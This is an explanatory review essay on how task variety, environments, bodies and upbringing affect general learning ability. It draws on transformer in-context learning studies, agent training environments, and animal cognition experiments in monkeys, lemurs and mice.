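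Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a threshold with images. They made new tasks out of a standard set of handwritten digits by mixing up the pixels in a random but consistent way and shuffling the ten labels. A transformer saw a series of labelled images from one such task and had to label the next. It needed at least 8,192 tasks before it could learn unfamiliar ones. (Size mattered here too, because small networks didn't reach this stage.)

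As the number of tasks grew, the networks went through three phases. At first they memorised the tasks and gained nothing from the examples in a sequence. Next they used the examples to identify which known task a sequence came from, much as the two-task learner chooses between its slopes. The examples helped with new tasks only in the third phase.

Kirsch and colleagues trained networks on altered digits alone, then tested them on other kinds of images to see how far this ability extended. Each network saw 99 labelled examples and then labelled the hundredth. For comparison, they also used the same 99 examples to train by gradient descent, the ordinary method. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

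| Learner | Digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | Photographs of objects | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, in context | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Recurrent network, in context | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |

The transformer had acquired a learning procedure that beat gradient descent on all five sets, including four it had never trained on. It still scored poorly on photographs and house numbers, so "general-purpose" describes the aim better than the result. The recurrent network did worse than the transformer but better than chance, so Chan and colleagues' negative result doesn't hold for all training data. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the difference between architectures to memory. In their experiments, in-context learning depended more on how much information a network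 could keep about the examples than on how many parameters it had.

The number of tasks a learner needs depends on the learner and on what the tasks have in common. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of only about 2,900 tasks for a smaller transformer, and a higher threshold when each task had more slopes.

### How different do the tasks have to be?

A learner may gain no more from a thousand nearly identical tasks than from ten. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the number of tasks independently of how widely the tasks differed. Each regression task had ten slopes, so it can be pictured as an arrow in ten-dimensional space, with similar tasks pointing in similar directions. The training arrows all lay within a chosen angle of one central direction, while the test arrows could point anywhere.

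In the first experiment, the researchers drew a new task for every sequence, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited. Networks trained on tasks within a narrow angle still did badly outside it. When the angle reached about 120°, networks did equally well in all directions, including those they had never trained on. Noise in the examples raised this threshold to about 135°.

The achievement is smaller than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all possible arrows lie within 120° of a given direction, and more than 99% lie within 135°, so the networks had trained on most of the possible range before they mastered the rest. Still, the untrained part differed from the training data, since in the 120° case the most distant test arrows were at least 55° from any training arrow. The ideal learner for the training tasks would never guess a slope outside its trained range,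 so these networks, like those of Raventós and colleagues, became general by departing from that ideal.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, varying the angle over which the tasks were spread. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many similar tasks learned new tasks of the same kind but no others. Only networks trained on many widely spread tasks could handle the whole range. But within their trained range, the specialised networks predicted better than standard line fitting when they had seen only a few examples, as the two-task learner did with its familiar slope.

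### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued similar experiments for up to 50 million steps. They made every training sequence bursty, so copying a label from the context always gave the right answer. The networks learned to do this, then slowly lost the ability as in-weights learning replaced it. The training loss kept falling throughout.

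Making the network deeper didn't stop in-context learning from fading. Raising the number of characters from 1,600 to 12,800 slowed the fading, and so did making a few characters common and most rare, with $\alpha$ at 1. When $\alpha$ was 2, in-context learning never appeared. A penalty on large parameter values, like the third term in AlphaZero's loss function, worked best and seemed to stop the fading altogether.

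Raventós and colleagues saw something similar in their smaller networks. With 1,024 tasks or fewer, the networks came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away from it. With more tasks, they kept getting closer until training ended. The diversity of the data may therefore determine both whether a network learns a general method and how long it keeps it.

Singh and colleagues used small networks and a fixed set of images, and each image in the main experiment must have appeared more than ten thousand times. Developers don't normally repeat text nearly that often, and text has a long tail of rare items, which slowed the fading in the experiments. So the results don't imply that large language models are about to lose their in-context learning, but they do show that a learner can lose a general ability while its loss is still falling.

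### Do these results apply to large language models?

Kirsch, Raventós and Goddard all trained their networks on sequences that, unlike ordinary text, were each built as a small learning problem. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks trained on such sequences do something fundamentally different from language models. It cites a network that learned straight lines and cosine curves in context but failed on combinations of the two, whereas language models handle many different kinds of problem. If this is right, we can infer little from the figure of 8,192 tasks about how varied a language model's text must be. Chan and colleagues' experiment is closer to language-model training, because their networks could also succeed without learning in context.

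*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) tested the role of repetition in language models trained on ordinary text. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". Many researchers think these heads underlie much of in-context learning.

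Induction heads never formed when the models were trained on pieces of text of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeated pairs. To find out what kind of repetition matters, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text with word statistics taken from real text. They varied how often a token returned after an earlier appearance (frequency) and how often the same token followed it again (reliability). Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 but not with the two values swapped, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. Repetition therefore helps mainly when the token that followed earlier is a correct prediction of what comes next.

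This refines Chan and colleagues' account. A skewed distribution of word frequencies also mattered less than their work might suggest, and made a difference only where repetition was barely sufficient. Aoyama and colleagues could use the amount of text a model processed at each training step to predict when induction heads would form. Model size made no difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, but it is unknown whether that holds for much larger models. Induction heads may also explain only part of in-context learning, since other researchers found that a different set of heads is mainly responsible for learning a task from a few examples.

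The effect of longer contexts is less clear. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts delay induction heads, and suggests that bursts may help by bringing related items closer together. Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts made the heads appear after fewer training steps in their models, and attribute this to the models processing more text at each step. When they varied repetition separately, more repetition made the heads develop faster once they had begun to form, but had no clear effect on when they began.

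Repetition can also lead a model to learn too simple a strategy. *Contrast Matters* (2026), which extends this work to real language tasks, found that unless the examples in a context differ in how closely they relate to the question, a model may learn to copy labels from the context indiscriminately.

A model can learn to apply rules from examples without being trained on human language. Breslow and colleagues tested Evo2, a family of models trained mostly to predict the next letter in DNA. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another, for example by reversing it, and encoded the strings as DNA letters. Evo2 got better at applying a rule as the number of examples grew, much as a family of language models did when given the same problems in digits. With a single example, Evo2 did worse than a program that always gives the most common output. It was best at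 copying and local changes, while the language models did better when an answer depended on a summary of the whole string. DNA also contains many repeated patterns, so this result is compatible with Chan and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't show which features of DNA were responsible.

### The variety in natural data

Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, argue that learners often generalise better from rich, natural data than from the simplified data of laboratory experiments. In one of their examples, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed certain unusual sentence constructions from a language model's training text. The model could still handle them by combining simpler constructions, but only if it had seen the simpler ones with enough different words. This resembles the benefit of varied drawings in Chan and colleagues' experiment. Carvalho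 and Lampinen also cite image networks trained to sort photographs into fixed categories, whose internal features later proved useful for other tasks, such as medical diagnosis. They see similar benefits in interactive training environments and in enriched housing for rats.

Natural data are usually more varied, more repetitive and more plentiful than laboratory data, and any of these differences could explain these results. Kirsch and colleagues trained a learner on scrambled digits, which look like nothing in nature, and it could still handle images of clothing and Japanese characters. This suggests that variety matters more than realism, though natural data may be the easiest source of the right kind of variety.

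### Learning sets in monkeys

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment in which monkeys seemed to learn how to learn. A monkey chose between two objects, one of which hid food. The same object hid the food for several trials, and then the experimenter brought out a new pair. Medin (1972) reports that the monkeys worked through 344 of these problems. They solved the first ones gradually, but after hundreds of problems they usually chose correctly from the second trial on. Harlow called this acquired ability a learning set.

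The monkeys could only guess on the first trial of each problem, so they must have improved by making better use of what they learned from that trial. They needed only a simple rule, which was to choose the same object again if it had hidden food and otherwise switch to the other one. Remembering earlier objects doesn't help with a new pair. This makes Harlow's monkeys the closest animal parallel to Kirsch and colleagues' networks, which also went from learning particular tasks to learning new ones from examples.

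The numbers of problems are not comparable, because a monkey has to find out only which of two objects is correct, while Raventós and colleagues' networks had to estimate eight slopes. The monkeys also began with evolved brains and some experience of the world. We also don't know whether the monkeys learned in the same way. A trained network's parameters stay fixed while it learns in context, but a monkey's brain keeps changing. Chan and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus, a brain region that stores recent experiences, may act like a transformer's context, while slow learning in the cortex may resemble the training of the transformer's parameters.

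Harlow's problems were also all of one kind. In Goddard and colleagues' terms, the monkeys trained on many tasks from a narrow range, so their good performance on new pairs of objects doesn't show that they would learn a different kind of problem any faster.

Besides practice, learning to learn seems to need something that matures later than the ability to solve a single problem. Harlow, Harlow and colleagues (1960), in *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response*, compared monkeys aged 60 to 360 days. The ability to learn a first pair of objects stopped improving at about 150 days, but learning-set performance stayed below the adult level in every group, and the youngest monkeys hardly formed learning sets at all.

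Researchers went on to rank species by how quickly they formed learning sets, but the ranking partly measured eyesight. On visual problems, rhesus monkeys did much better than cats, and rats came near the bottom. Rats rely heavily on smell, though, and when researchers gave them 300 five-trial problems made from 16 smells, they did very well from the second trial on. In 1980 the psychologist Thomas argued that it may be impossible to rank species validly by how much or how fast they learn, because so many things besides intelligence affect their scores. He proposed comparing which kinds of learning each species is capable of instead.

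The smell experiment shows why the kind of learning matters. The correct choice was always the odd one out, so a rat that understood this could have chosen correctly on the first trial of a new problem. The rats had learned to learn from a single trial, but they showed no sign of knowing the rule that would have made that trial unnecessary. Later experiments with scented sand suggest that rats can learn a rule about whether smells match from as few as ten smells, so the earlier failure may not be a fixed limit of the species.

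The contrast between tests is even larger in mice. Carvalho and Lampinen describe a standard two-choice task in which mice typically need 10,000 trials to reach about 67% correct. In a burrow-like maze with 63 junctions, mice found an efficient route after about ten rewards. The two tasks are too different to compare learning speeds directly, but someone who had seen only the first would badly underestimate mice. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer may have been at a similar disadvantage with photographs, because 99 examples are very few for any learner that has never seen a photograph.

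## Do changing environments and capable bodies produce generalists?

A learner's actions change its environment, whereas a set of training examples stays the same whatever the learner does. A monkey that strips a tree of fruit has to find another tree, and a program that deletes a file can't read it afterwards. Some environments may push a learner towards general ability, while others mostly reward it for perfecting one routine.

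### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo named two opposing views about how many environments lead readily to general intelligence. The easy paths hypothesis is that many do. The hard paths hypothesis is that few do, and that even a complicated mixture of many tasks will usually produce a learner with narrow skills.

Ngo distinguishes how useful general intelligence would be in an environment from how easily training could reach it. A general learner might have the lowest loss, but gradient descent won't find it if the small steps towards it don't lower the loss, or if steps towards a narrow trick lower the loss sooner.

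Ngo's main argument comes from the history of AI. Programs mastered chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft, which researchers once expected to require general intelligence, without becoming able to do much else. He argues that this happened because networks learn what their feedback rewards, and each piece of feedback concerns one specific task. The loss doesn't measure performance on tasks the network wasn't trained on. Developers can add more training tasks, but they can't cover everything they would like a general system to do. Ngo expected methods that discourage memorising to help, but was unsure whether they would produce the kind of broad generalisation that lets people do mathematics.

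Ngo also imagines giving an animal species as many neurons as people have, without adding weight or energy needs. People then leave the species alone for about a hundred million years, while only its brain evolves. If easy paths are common, many species should end up able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Ngo expects that most would only gain more narrow skills, because solitary animals would have little use for language, many species lack limbs suited to complex tools, and some would soon exploit other animals so well that more intelligence brought no benefit.

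This is an intuition about an experiment nobody can run. The nearest real case is the guppies bred for larger brains, which did become more flexible, but a 9% difference in brain size is far too small to settle the question. We can't simply cite human evolution as a counterexample either, because only environments that produced intelligent observers contain anyone who could ask the question. Ngo lists many features of our ancestors' lives that might have been necessary, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods and dexterous fingers. If several of them had to coincide, a suitable training environment could be hard to design.

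Several readers disagreed with Ngo. One argued that environments weren't holding AI back, since researchers had never lacked a good Go simulator, and existing collections of video games were still too hard for any single program. Ngo replied that better environments might still bring faster progress. He asked whether researchers with 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on. Another reader pointed out that evolution had to develop language from nothing, although speaking is of little use until others can understand. A language model gets a finished language in its training text. Ngo accepted this and edited his essay.

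GPT-3 was the hardest evidence to reconcile with Ngo's view. One reader took its generality to suggest that a suitable environment might not be so hard to design, and Ngo agreed that the environment now seemed to matter less than he had thought. He still doubted that a model could learn to reason from predicting text alone. He saw GPT-3 as similar to the game programs because it did very well at its task, arguably without being able to reason, but he considered it weaker evidence.

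That doubt looks weaker now that language models can solve graduate-level science problems. But DeepSeek's gains in mathematics came from adding reinforcement learning to text prediction, so they don't refute a claim about text prediction alone. Text is also an unusual environment because generally intelligent people wrote it and it covers nearly everything they do. General intelligence could be easy to reach by training on text even if it is hard to reach in most other environments.

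### Why unpredictable conditions might favour general ability

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis in biology, general intelligence evolves because it helps animals survive novel or unpredictable conditions. A flexible animal, for example, can find something else to eat when its usual food disappears.

Learning should beat a fixed preference when conditions change between generations but stay stable long enough for an animal to learn them. Suppose an animal lives for 100 days and only one of two foods is nourishing. A specialist is born preferring one food, while a learner eats badly for its first ten days as it finds out which is better. If the good food never changes, a specialist with the right preference eats well for 100 days and the learner for 90. If the good food is picked at random for each generation, the specialist eats well for 50 days on average and the learner still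 does for 90. If it is picked at random every day, the specialist averages 50 good days and the learner only 45, because what it learns one day doesn't help it the next.

The learner in this example only needs to learn about food. Changeable conditions can therefore favour learning without favouring general ability. The hypothesis explains general ability only if the surprises are also too varied for one specialised kind of learning to handle.

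Burkart and colleagues doubt the cognitive buffer hypothesis for a different reason. They argue that large brains can evolve only in animals that develop slowly and usually survive, however useful flexibility might be to others. Holekamp and Miikkulainen's commentary offers octopuses as an exception. Most octopuses are solitary and short-lived, and many predators hunt them. Yet they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates, use tools, play and recognise individual people. Octopuses are a good counterexample to Burkart and colleagues' rule but weaker support for the hypothesis, because we can't tell from this example whether unpredictable conditions, predators or the difficulty of controlling eight arms enlarged their brains.

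### Food and company in lemurs

*The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs* (De Petrillo, Nair and colleagues, 2022) tests whether diet or social life better explains differences between related animals. It compares four kinds of lemur that differ in one or the other.

| Lemurs | Diet | Social group |
|---|---|---|
| Ruffed lemurs | Mostly fruit | About 6 animals |
| Coquerel's sifakas | Leaves | About 5 animals |
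| Ring-tailed lemurs | Fruit and leaves | About 16 animals, with a complex hierarchy |
| Mongoose lemurs | Fruit and leaves | Small groups based on a pair |

Fruit is harder to find than leaves because it ripens in different places at different times. If difficult foraging favours intelligence, fruit-eating ruffed lemurs should outperform leaf-eating sifakas. If a complex social life favours it, ring-tailed lemurs should outperform mongoose lemurs, whose social groups are simpler.

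The researchers gave 39 captive lemurs four tests of cognitive control, which includes holding back an impulse, remembering something briefly and changing a habit that has stopped working. In the first test, a lemur could take a small piece of food immediately or wait 15 or 30 seconds for a piece eight times larger. Ruffed lemurs chose to wait more often than sifakas, and ring-tailed lemurs more often than mongoose lemurs, as both hypotheses predicted. Results from the other tests did not support the social hypothesis. In reversal learning, sifakas did worse than all the others, while ring-tailed and mongoose lemurs did not differ. Only ruffed lemurs were clearly better than chance at the A-not-B task, although they did not outperform sifakas by a statistically significant margin. No group reliably remembered where the food was after five seconds, so the memory test was too hard to be of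 much use.

Fear and lack of interest don't explain the sifakas' poor results. They spent more time near new objects than ring-tailed or mongoose lemurs did, and they tried longer than ring-tailed lemurs to open a locked box.

De Petrillo and colleagues conclude that ecology matters more than social life for cognitive control in lemurs, but the result depends heavily on the leaf-eating sifakas. The study had 39 animals but only four lemur species, so the test of each hypothesis depended mainly on one comparison. Sifakas also belong to a different family from the other three species, so some other inherited difference could explain the result. The lemurs with mixed diets did about as well as the fruit-eaters at reversal learning, so the data are better explained by leaf-eaters doing badly than by flexibility increasing with the amount of fruit in the diet.

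The design of the tests also favoured the ecological hypothesis to some extent, because in all of them an animal looked for food alone. De Petrillo and colleagues note that ring-tailed lemurs had outperformed mongoose lemurs in earlier tests of social cognition. Even the four control tests did not fit a single ability. Three contributed to one component, which explained 38.5% of the variance, while the A-not-B task contributed to a second.

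MacLean and colleagues' comparison of self-control, which covered many more species, points in the same direction. Among its 23 primate species, those with more varied diets did better, but those living in larger groups did not. Neither study measured how unpredictable the animals' habitats were. If a fruit tree ripens every June, an animal could find the ripe fruit with a specialised memory for places and seasons.

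### Rewarding curiosity in a maze

Holekamp and Miikkulainen also cite a computer experiment to support the cognitive buffer hypothesis. In *Curiosity Search*, Stanton and Clune (2016) evolved simulated wheeled robots in mazes with coloured doors. Opening each colour of door counted as a separate skill because it needed its own connections in the robot's network.

An earlier method called Novelty Search rewards robots for behaving differently from one another. This tends to produce specialists, since one robot can be different by going east and another by going west. Curiosity Search instead rewards a robot for reaching parts of the maze it hasn't visited in its lifetime, even if every other robot has already visited them.

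Curiosity Search produced robots that explored more of the maze than standard Novelty Search did. A version of Novelty Search that rewarded variety within each robot's lifetime came close, and combining the two methods worked best. In one of the mazes in *Curiosity Search*, the members of every population together covered the whole area, even when they were all specialists, so a population can have every skill without containing a generalist.

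The experiment supports rewarding breadth, but it doesn't test whether a changing environment produces breadth. The robots evolved in fixed mazes and could not learn within their lifetimes. They also had a built-in compass that pointed towards unexplored areas, so a robot could do well by following it and opening whatever door was in the way.

A follow-up, *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018), applied the idea to agents learning video games, rewarding them for visiting as many different game states as possible within each attempt. The agents matched the best methods of the time on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires a lot of exploration, and doubled a standard method's performance on Seaquest. These results show better exploration of particular games, but not whether a curious agent would learn an unfamiliar game faster.

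### Generated game worlds

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, varied the worlds in which its agents trained. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a huge collection of computer-generated three-dimensional worlds and games. Agents learned by reinforcement learning, and each generation started by learning from the best agent of the previous one. On games outside the training set, the final agents failed completely on only a small percentage, all of which were impossible for people too. Many of the games had several players, so competition between agents may also have contributed to this result.

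*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compared a later DeepMind agent, AdA, with people on 30 new hand-made tasks. Both improved with repeated trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the people, especially in the first few trials. One version of the comparison divides each side's scores by its own maximum, which makes the speed of improvement easier to compare but hides any difference in how well they played.

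These agents were much more general than AlphaZero, because a single agent could handle many games it had never played. But all the games came from the same family of simulated worlds. Goddard and colleagues' regression networks had a similar limit when trained on many tasks from a narrow range.

### Two thousand software environments

By 2026 much of the work on general agents had moved to language models that operate software. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 training environments, each with a database and a set of tools, which are small programs the model can call to read or change the data. To book a flight, for example, a model might check the available seats, make the booking and update a calendar. The researchers took themes from real software services and product documents, and used AI agents to collect matching data from the web and write the tools. The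 average task takes more than 20 turns of interaction.

They then varied the number of training environments from none to 1,978 and measured performance on four sets of tool-use tests. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the improvement coming between 10 and 500 environments.

The number of environments may not explain all of this rise. The starting score matches that of the original model, Qwen3-8B, before the new training. Dong and colleagues normally begin by training the model on 40,000 worked examples from a stronger model, which could account for part of the gain. The rise between 10 and 500 environments is better evidence that variety helps, provided the amount of training stayed the same. Half of the total rise came from one test, web search.

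The tests were new to the model but not very different from its training. Some training themes came from services that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to software, and one of the benchmarks also uses such services. The table compares the original model with the fully trained version on some individual tests.

| Test | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
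| Searching the web | 7.0% | 47.0% |
| Helping a shop's customers | 34.0% | 72.8% |
| Helping an airline's customers | 26.5% | 40.0% |
| Using a Postgres database | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Using GitHub, a site for sharing code | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Operating a web browser | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Short function-calling exercises | 90.2% | 83.3% |

The model became much better at searching and customer service, but it got worse at the short exercises. Its score on this browser test did not change, although Dong and colleagues report a substantial improvement on a different browser test. Their reported average of 61.8% for customer service is too high because it includes only two of the three parts. With the airline part included, the average would be 54.6%.

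Tests less like database work are a better measure of how general the improvement was. The trained model beat the original on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but scored only 6.5%. It also did better on programming and research tasks, and no worse at mathematics. Training on many software environments therefore seems to help somewhat with other kinds of tasks, though it helps most with tasks similar to those in training.

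Other results suggest that the number of environments isn't decisive. In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built only 85 environments and report better results than methods that often used five times as many. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model on 1,000 tasks in just one environment, a simulated shop for computer parts. The model's success rate on new tasks in the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and it also gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks.

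The model's largest gain outside its training environment was on a similar task, another test of customer service for a shop. But it also gained 6.8 points on a benchmark that covers 32 software applications. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, the company that makes the simulated shop, so an independent replication would be valuable. If the result holds, training in one detailed environment can improve skills that are useful elsewhere, at least in a model that has already learned a great deal from text.

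### New tasks and new rules

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that researchers often confuse adding tasks with adding environments. A new task changes the goal, constraints or starting conditions, while a new environment changes the rules, such as which actions are available, what they do, what the agent can observe or what feedback it gets. In chess, winning from an unfamiliar position is a new task, and a game in which bishops move like knights is a new environment.

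They also define how different two environments $E$ and $E'$ are from the agent's point of view:

$$d_{\text{beh}}(E,E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\, P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of behaving, chosen from a set $\Pi$, and $z_{1:H}$ is a record of what the agent observes, does and receives as feedback over $H$ steps. $D$ measures how much the probabilities of the possible records differ between the two environments. The formula uses the behaviour that produces the largest difference. If that difference is zero, the agent can't distinguish the environments using any behaviour in $\Pi$, however different their code is.

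A large distance is harder to interpret, because the formula measures how different two environments look to an agent, which can be a poor guide to how much the agent has to relearn. If someone translated every message in an environment from English into French, the records would differ almost completely, but a model fluent in both languages would barely need to adapt.

The distinction between tasks and rules can also mislead in the other direction. Chess960 is almost a new task under the old rules, yet the chess network that Lomasov and colleagues studied played it much worse than ordinary chess. Agent-World's databases count as different environments because they have different tools, but the model calls all those tools in much the same way.

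Zhang and colleagues accept that adding tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work under the same rules. They claim that an agent that must adapt to unfamiliar rules needs to train under different sets of rules. This is plausible, but their position paper doesn't include an experiment comparing the two approaches. Someone could train one copy of a model on 1,000 tasks in a single environment and another on one task in each of 1,000 environments, with the same total training, and then test both under unfamiliar rules.

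### Does a learner need a flexible body?

An animal gains little from thinking of a new action if its body can't carry it out. Holekamp and Miikkulainen use this to explain why intelligence might evolve more readily in octopuses and primates. A mutation that makes behaviour less fixed can produce useful new actions in an animal with flexible limbs, and natural selection can then favour it, but the same mutation might have no useful effect in an animal whose body can do only a few things. Ngo uses a similar idea in a thought experiment, where he doubts that most animals would benefit from general tool use.

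Flexible limbs are not enough for human-level intelligence. Elephants lack it despite having a trunk that can handle objects, large brains, long lives and a rich social life. Hands also aren't necessary for an ape's level of ability, since ravens reach it without them, though a beak can do some of what hands do. Tool use seems to matter less than we might expect. Chimpanzees habitually use tools and bonobos don't, yet experiments haven't shown that chimpanzees are clearly more intelligent. This isn't evidence against the importance of capable bodies, because the two apes have very similar hands.

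In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), Gupta, Savarese and colleagues used a simulation to study how environments, bodies and learning affect one another. Each run began with 576 simulated animals whose limbs were arranged differently. Each animal's neural network learned to control its body by reinforcement learning. The program then repeatedly picked four animals, made a slightly altered copy of the most successful one's body, and trained a network to control the new body from scratch. A run tested about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations.

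Some populations evolved on flat ground, some on ground with hills, steps and rubble, and some on the same rough ground where they also had to push a box to a target. The box-pushing populations often evolved forward-reaching arms. To compare the results, Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new networks to control them in eight other tasks, including climbing a slope, exploring and moving a ball.

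Bodies from the hardest environment did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. The advantage was larger when the networks had only a fifth as much training, so these bodies also made learning faster. The researchers attribute this to the bodies being more stable and using less energy. In all three environments, later generations needed less practice to match their ancestors' performance. This is an example of the Baldwin effect, in which evolution makes it easier to learn what earlier generations learned slowly.

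The experiment is good evidence that a demanding environment can produce bodies that help with many physical tasks. It is weaker evidence about general cognitive ability, because all eight tasks involve movement or pushing things, and the networks didn't evolve. To test whether flexible limbs make intelligence more useful, researchers could keep the bodies fixed and let the brains evolve, with larger brains using more energy. If the argument is right, animals with more flexible limbs should evolve more capable brains in the same environment.

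Language models are the most serious challenge to the idea that general ability needs a body. They learn mainly from text, but they handle a much wider range of intellectual problems than any robot in these simulations. Defenders of the idea can reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so a model may benefit indirectly from their physical experience. Software tools also let a model take varied actions, which could serve some of the same purposes as limbs.

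Both replies are reasonable, but even if they are right, the learner itself can do without a physical body. XLand's agents had simulated worlds to act in and no human demonstrations to learn from. They became general within those worlds, while language models became general across much of what people write about. The two kinds of system differ in size and many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a body. It does suggest that broad experience, even second-hand, can make up for the lack of one.

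## How do early experience and upbringing change general ability?

Upbringing can change an animal's general ability or just teach it particular skills. A rat that grew up among tunnels may run mazes well without being better at telling odours apart. To separate these effects, researchers have to change what an animal experiences and then test it on tasks that don't resemble that experience. The most direct experiments train working memory, which holds information briefly while a learner uses it. Most hard tasks require working memory, so improving it might help with all of them.

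### Working memory training in mice

In *Working Memory Training Promotes General Cognitive Abilities in Genetically Heterogeneous Mice* (2010), Light, Kolata and colleagues trained mice in two mazes that each offered eight choices. They then gave the mice five learning tasks and combined the results into a score for general ability (g). Trained mice scored 0.94 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. The analysis covered only 27 mice, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

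Wass, Sauce and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*, describe a pair of mazes that tax a mouse's memory. The mouse collects food from the eight arms of each maze and does best if it never returns to an empty arm. Once it has learned to do this in each maze separately, it has to alternate between three choices in a black maze and three in a grey one until it has found all the food. The mazes share landmarks, so the mouse easily confuses its visits to one with its visits to the other. When the alternation began, the mice made many more errors, and they didn't improve over two days.

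Working memory training seems to help mice learn partly because it demands selective attention, the ability to concentrate on what is relevant and ignore the rest. Light reports in *Working memory training increases general learning abilities in CD-1 outbred mice* that training helped less when it demanded less selective attention. If the mice had benefited only from handling or from practice at looking for food, the easier version should have worked about as well.

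A later experiment from the same laboratory added two comparison groups. Matzel's *Dopamine D1 sensitivity in the prefrontal cortex predicts general cognitive abilities* describes 14 mice that trained for 12 days, 14 that spent the same time in the maze without training, and 12 that stayed in their cages. The trained mice had higher g scores than both other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Based on the published statistics, a mouse's group accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the scores.

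A higher g score doesn't have to mean that a mouse got better at everything, because the score is a weighted average. Suppose there are $k$ equally weighted tests with an average correlation of $r$, and training improves $m$ of them by $\delta$ standard deviations each. The combined score then rises by

$$d = \frac{m\,\delta}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)r}}$$

standard deviations. In Matzel's experiment, the first component explained 36% of the variance across five tests, which implies an average correlation of 0.2 and makes the denominator 3. If training improved two of the tests by one standard deviation and did nothing for the other three, the combined score would still rise by 0.67. This is a realistic worry, because the training took place in mazes, and finding a way through a maze is one of the tasks that this laboratory uses to measure g. Matzel claims only that training can help with "at least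 some" of the tests. Separate results for the tasks least like a maze, such as telling odours apart, would therefore be more informative than the combined score.

### Dopamine and the trained brain

Matzel also looked for a change in the brain that could explain the improvement. Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, and the D1 receptor is one of the proteins that detect it. When untrained mice received a drug that stimulates D1 receptors, those with higher g scores showed more active cells in the prelimbic cortex, a region near the front of the brain. The correlation was 0.48 in 24 mice. Two other regions showed no significant relationship.

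Working memory training increased the same brain response, which suggests that training acts on something that also makes some mice better learners to begin with. However, Matzel measured the response in mice that had not taken the learning tests, so the experiment can't show whether the mice whose brains changed most also improved most.

Mice with high and low g scores had about the same number of D1 receptors, so Wass and colleagues tested whether high scorers replaced their receptors at a different rate than low scorers. They measured g in 98 mice and gave the highest and lowest scorers a drug that permanently disables the receptors. After three days, when the mice had replaced some of the receptors, mice with higher g had more new receptors ($r = 0.57$). There was no significant correlation after one day or twelve. The three-day correlation is probably weaker among ordinary mice, because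 the researchers left out the middle scorers, which inflates a correlation.

In a second experiment, Wass and colleagues divided 32 mice into two groups with similar g scores. One group did the alternating-maze task, and the other only explored the mazes. Two hours after the last session, the first group had a much higher density of D1 receptors. This shows that demands on memory can change the receptors quickly. The experiment didn't test whether training raises g, because the researchers measured g only beforehand.

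### Memory training in people

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which training helps with a closely related task, from far transfer, in which it helps with a very different one. Gobet and Sala's *Cognitive training* (2023) gives the examples of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) or at Chinese (far). If memory training improves general ability, it should produce far transfer.

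*Limited training and transfer effects in older and young adults* (2024), a typical recent trial, gave people 12 sessions of a task in which they compared each item in a series with one they had seen a few items earlier. Young adults got better at the harder levels of this task, but the training did not improve performance on other tasks in either young or older adults.

Researchers can combine the many trials of this kind in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies.

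| Test after memory training | Average advantage of the trained group (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| The trained task, or one very similar | about 0.8 |
| Other working memory tasks | about 0.3 |
| Verbal and nonverbal ability, reading, arithmetic | under 0.1 |

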